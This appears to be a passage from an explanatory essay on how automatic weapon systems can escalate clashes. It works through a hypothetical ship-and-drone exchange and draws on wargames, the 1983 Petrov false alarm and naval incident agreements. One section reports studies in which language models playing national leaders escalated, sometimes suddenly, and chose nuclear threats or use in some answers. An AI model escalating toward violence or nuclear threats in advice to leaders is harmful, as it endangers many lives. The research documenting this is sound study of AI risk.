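A mistaken shot can lead to many more deaths if the other country shoots back. Retaliation is more likely when the shot hits a ship or an aircraft than when it destroys a missile. The risk grows when the other side's reply is also automatic, because the two systems then respond to each other under rules that nobody has tested together.

### Two reasonable rules

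Suppose country A has a patrol ship guarding an offshore gas platform. The ship's gun automatically fires warning shots ahead of anything that comes within 10 kilometres. Country B has a frigate 30 kilometres from A's ship, with a surveillance drone flying ahead of the frigate. B's system treats gunfire towards any of its forces as a hostile act, and automatically fires a missile at the ship that fired.

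Each rule makes sense by itself. Warning shots give a stray craft a chance to turn away, and the US standing rules call for a warning when circumstances permit. B's rule allows for the limits of radar, which cannot show whether shells that fall 500 metres ahead of a drone were meant as a warning or missed their target.

The drone flies towards A's ship at 60 metres a second. Both sides' missiles fly at 300.

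| Time | What happens | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The drone comes within 15 km, and A's ship calls it on a frequency that its operator does not monitor | B's operator could turn the drone round |
| 83 s | The drone reaches 10 km and A's gun fires warning shots | A's officer had 83 seconds to take the gun out of automatic mode |
| 90 s | B's software classifies the shells as a hostile act and launches a missile at A's ship | B's officer had about 7 seconds to press hold fire |
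| 157 s | A's defences shoot down the missile 10 km from the ship | Nobody has reason to |
| 165 s | A's captain fires two missiles at B's frigate | The captain could wait, since no other missile is on its way |
| 265 s | A's missiles reach the frigate | B's crew can only try to shoot them down |

The two ships go from a warning shot to a missile attack on a crewed frigate in about three minutes. Someone could have stopped the exchange at most of these points, but B's officer had very little time to do so.

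Suppose drones cross the 10-kilometre line ten times a year. A's officer fails to prevent the warning shots half the time, B's officer fails to stop the missile nine times in ten, and A's captain fires back one time in five. If these events are independent, 9 per cent of crossings lead to an attack on B's frigate, or nearly one a year. If B's system needed its officer's approval to fire, and the officer wrongly gave approval one time in ten, the rate would fall to one attack in ten years. In a real crisis the events would probably not be independent, because everyone would be more willing to fire.

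The automatic interception at 157 seconds saved A's crew and gave their captain time to think, without widening the fight. The fight widened when B automatically attacked the ship that had fired. Phalanx and Iron Dome could not have made that attack, because they only shoot at what is coming towards the things they defend. A government can therefore keep most of the benefit of automatic defence while requiring a person to approve any shot at the attacker's ships, aircraft or launchers.

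To find this problem, each country's reviewers would have to simulate the other side's likely rules as well as their own, and the other side's rules are usually secret. Testing only their own system would not reveal the problem, because both systems worked as intended.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a fictional case of the same mechanism on a much larger scale. Leaders write "red lines" into the software of huge drone fleets to look tough during negotiations. One violation triggers a response that crosses another red line, and leaders who want to loosen the rules fear looking weak. The story is not evidence that this will happen, but its political point is plausible, because a minister can tighten an automatic rule quickly and may find it embarrassing to reverse.

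### War at machine speed

In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre calls this kind of runaway exchange a "flash war". He compares it to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to push American share prices down by about 9 per cent before they recovered most of the loss, all in little more than half an hour. During the crash, a Chicago futures market automatically paused trading in an important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Scharre worries that two armed forces have no authority above them that can stop both at once.

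Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who studied automation bias, also thinks that conventional autonomous weapons could make crises less stable. According to *Risky Business*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research group, he warned that fighting at machine speed can make a country lose faster as well as win faster. A government that expects to lose within hours if the enemy moves first has more reason to move first.

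RAND tested some of these ideas in a wargame for its report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players commanded forces that included autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve. This is dangerous because a country that switches to automatic mode as a threat gives up some of its ability to hold back just when it most needs it, and its opponent may not notice the signal. RAND also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to de-escalate.

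The report describes itself as exploratory. One game shows that experienced people can imagine a path to accidental escalation, and planners can use it to look for that path in their own orders. It cannot show how likely the path is, because the players knew that nobody would die and the designers decided how the machines behaved.

A dependable defence could also slow a crisis, because a side that can survive the first shot has less reason to fire first, as Schelling argued. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) makes the related argument that the more confident a government is that it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI to react faster. He adds that there is not yet enough evidence to measure AI's effect on nuclear stability.

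Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 gives some support to the argument for waiting. Israel and its allies shot down most of the drones and missiles, President Biden urged Israel to treat that as a victory, and Israel replied five days later with a small strike. Israel's government would have found such restraint much harder if several hundred Israelis had died. But strong defences can also make attacking less dangerous for the attacker, and Israel still had good missile defences when it and the United States went to war with Iran in February 2026.

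Leaders also have to know how good their defences are. Horowitz describes "hype periods", when people think a new technology works better than it does, and "trust gaps", when they think it works worse. A government that overrates its defences may accept a first shot and find that its interceptors miss. A government that underrates them may attack early for fear of a strike that they could have stopped. Uncertainty about interception rates therefore complicates decisions in a crisis as well as estimates of lives saved.

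### Do mistaken shots start wars?

The two Gulf cases are mildly reassuring. Iraq apologised for the attack on USS Stark, and the United States accepted that it was a mistake. Iran said that USS Vincennes had destroyed its airliner deliberately, but did not attack American forces in revenge. About two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire with Iraq. Some historians think it did so partly because its leaders feared that the United States was entering the war. In both cases governments had days to decide what to do, so neither shows what happens when software responds in seven seconds.

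Leaders seem to find it easier to avoid retaliating when the aircraft they lost had no crew. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) uses these cases to introduce a theory called "remote-controlled restraint". It predicts that leaders will retaliate less over a drone because losing one does less damage to their forces and angers them less than losing a crewed aircraft.

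Lin-Greenberg tested the theory with American national security professionals. Each group played through a crisis in which an enemy shot down a US military aircraft, then planned a response. He randomly varied whether the aircraft had a crew and kept the rest of the scenario the same. He repeated the game with different groups, then ran a survey experiment with military officers as a check. According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk he gave, every team proposed retaliatory strikes when the aircraft had a crew, and none did when it was a drone.

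That difference is very large, and because the design was random, the crises are unlikely to explain it. But a wargame usually involves few teams, and the players did not face voters or grieving families. They were also American, so the games are weaker evidence of how leaders elsewhere would react.

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a surveillance drone that cost about $130 million. The two governments disagreed about whether the drone had entered Iranian airspace. Lin-Greenberg reports that President Trump pointed out that "we had nobody in the drone" and said that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) also concludes that the lack of a crew kept the shootdown from starting a broader war.

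However, Trump said afterwards that he had been ready to strike three Iranian sites but called off the attack ten minutes before it began, after a general told him that about 150 people would die. He thought that many deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of a drone. The case supports Lin-Greenberg's theory of what leaders care about, but his wargames may overstate their restraint, since none of his teams proposed the strike that Trump nearly carried out.

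Drones may also cause more clashes, because leaders risk less by sending them. In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to widen. The total risk depends on which effect is larger. Suppose ten encounters a year each have a 5 per cent chance of widening, so that the expected number that widen is 0.5. If drones raise the number of encounters to 30 and cut the chance to 1 per cent, the expected number falls to 0.3. With 100 encounters at 1 per cent, it rises to 1.

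Software will apply this restraint only if someone programs it to. In the exchange between A and B, A first fired at B's drone and missed. B's leaders would probably have let the matter pass, but B's system fired a missile at a crewed ship. A rule that allowed automatic replies only to protect people would have stopped the exchange before B's system fired.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported that American nuclear missiles were on their way. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later explained that the computer showed only five missiles, and he did not believe the United States would start a nuclear war with so few. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for the flames of launching missiles.

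Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may be too strong, because Oko could not launch anything, and Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch. They might have waited for ground radars to confirm an attack. But they would have had only minutes, at a time of great tension, and a report from Petrov, the watch officer, would have made the alarm more believable.

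Petrov compared the computer's conclusion with what he knew from another source about how a real attack would probably look, which the Patriot crews in 2003 could not easily do. Horowitz worries that a country with more faith in its warning software might employ fewer watch officers, or that the officers might stop questioning the software. Engineers would also have to train such software on simulated attacks, since there are no real nuclear attacks of this kind to learn from.

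The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a system meant to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. Accounts of it differ, but most agree that after detecting a nuclear attack it would try to reach the General Staff, and would pass on the authority to launch if nobody answered. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, later defended it by arguing that leaders who were sure of retaliation could wait to see whether an alarm was false. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on Perimeter never treating a communications failure as a sign that the leaders were dead.

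### What the language-model games test

Researchers have recently run many crisis games in which large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, take the place of human leaders. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models play the leaders of invented countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and that most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions.

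The largest recent study, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues' *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), put 151 scenarios to eight newer models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in between 8 and 23 per cent of answers, nearly all of them threats. Each model answered every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, which would make the models hard to rely on for advice in a crisis.

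The design of a game also affects the result. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 games between three models, and no model ever chose to give way or withdraw. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found that their models avoided war until one side was explicitly ordered to settle a border dispute on its own terms, though they ran each version only a few times.

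All these studies test the advice that a chatbot might give to a president or a general. The software in a Phalanx gun compares a track with fixed criteria; it doesn't give advice or reason about deterrence. Connecting two such systems in a simulator would be a better test of it.

### Who decided to fight?

If A and B ended up at war, nobody in either government would have decided to start it. The philosopher Donovan Phillips thinks this is a serious moral problem even when the machine is right. In *The Automation of Authority*, Phillips (2021) imagines a government that has deployed autonomous weapons in peacetime without giving them a particular objective. The weapons detect that an armed group is about to attack, determine that diplomacy cannot stop it, and destroy the threat without harming civilians. Officials learn of this too late to intervene, and Phillips asks, "Who went to war here?"

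His question comes from just war theory, which holds that only a proper authority, usually a state that represents its people, may begin a war. In his example, no person in the government chose to fight this group. He concludes that weapons that start fights on their own cannot meet this requirement.

Phillips gives two replies to the objection that the government authorised the weapons in advance. First, some supporters of autonomous weapons, such as the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, want them to enforce the law impartially, in which case the weapons would be acting for justice and not on behalf of the state. Second, the people in whose name a war is fought and the people it is meant to help should be able to veto it, which they cannot do if an attack ends before they hear of it.

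The first reply works only against people who share MacIntosh's ambition. A navy that leaves a gun in automatic mode only wants it to protect a ship. The second reply is better, but its strength depends on what the government authorised. A minister who permits automatic fire at missiles heading for a ship knows what kind of act that will be, and can withdraw the permission at any time. The missile is already a use of force, so shooting it down does not start the hostilities.

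B's rule is much harder to defend in this way. The minister who approved automatic return fire may have pictured an enemy trying to sink the frigate and never thought of a warning shot at a drone. Advance authorisation is a convincing defence only in cases the authority considered. If the minister did not consider a warning shot, B's missile looks like Phillips's example.

Rules of engagement also let human captains fire in self-defence, so a captain can start a fight that no minister chose. Phillips's argument applies less strongly to captains, because a captain is an officer of the state who can see when a situation is not one the order was meant for, and can refuse to fire. Delegating to people is therefore safer, but a captain can still make a fatal mistake, as the captain of the Vincennes did when his ship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

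B could not escape legal responsibility by blaming its software. The United Nations articles on state responsibility, which Phillips cites, treat the acts of a state's organs as acts of the state, even when those organs exceed their instructions. B would therefore have to answer for the missile afterwards, but that does not mean a proper authority made the decision. Phillips leaves open whether governments should ban such weapons or rethink the requirement of proper authority. He wrote mainly about fights with armed groups, where it is less clear who may declare war than it is between two navies.

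### Agreements and hotlines

Rival navies have dealt with a similar problem. In the 1960s American and Soviet ships and aircraft often harassed one another, and in May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required ships to stay clear of one another and banned them from aiming weapons at passing ships of the other side or launching anything towards them. It also required pilots to be careful near ships. Officers from both navies met every year to review the incidents that still occurred.

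Each navy could see whether the other was aiming guns at it, so the agreement worked without either side inspecting the other's weapons or reading its secret orders. The agreement could not prevent deliberate clashes. In February 1988, Soviet warships rammed two American ones in the Black Sea to push them out of waters that Moscow claimed, but neither side fired.

The 1972 text would not have covered B's drone, because it defines aircraft as manned. Horowitz proposes a new Autonomous Incidents Agreement on the same model, which would give governments a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. It could build on the talks that the American and Chinese armed forces already hold about encounters at sea. The idea is practical, but limiting it to machine learning would be a mistake, because software from the 1980s could apply the rules that led A and B to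 fight.

A useful agreement could begin with conduct that both sides can observe. Governments could promise that their systems will not answer warning shots automatically, that they will call drones on an agreed frequency, and that a person will approve any attack on a crewed ship. An opponent would discover a broken promise the first time a system fired a missile in response, but by then the missile could have killed people.

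Stricter arms control would need better verification. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, although a treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No instrument can check a firing rule in this way, and an engineer could change the rule after the inspectors left. Fujimoto and Benz therefore see a role for confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation, while governments work out what they might later agree to limit.

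A hotline is too slow to stop an exchange that lasts three minutes, though it can help to prevent the next one. It also works only if somebody uses it. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed deep inside Pakistan. The two countries have military hotlines, but Pakistan complained that India had not warned it. India took two days to acknowledge the accident in public. Pakistan tracked the missile and did not retaliate. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

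The newest channel is between the same two countries. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In an earlier, narrower agreement in November 2024, Biden and Xi said that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

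It is unclear whether the channel would cover a warship's automatic gun, since the two governments may not regard such a gun as AI. If it does, the officials who run the channel should agree in peacetime what each side will report after an unintended shot, how quickly, and with what evidence. A radar recording and the firing log, sent within the hour, would be more persuasive than a minister's assurance that a software error caused the shot.
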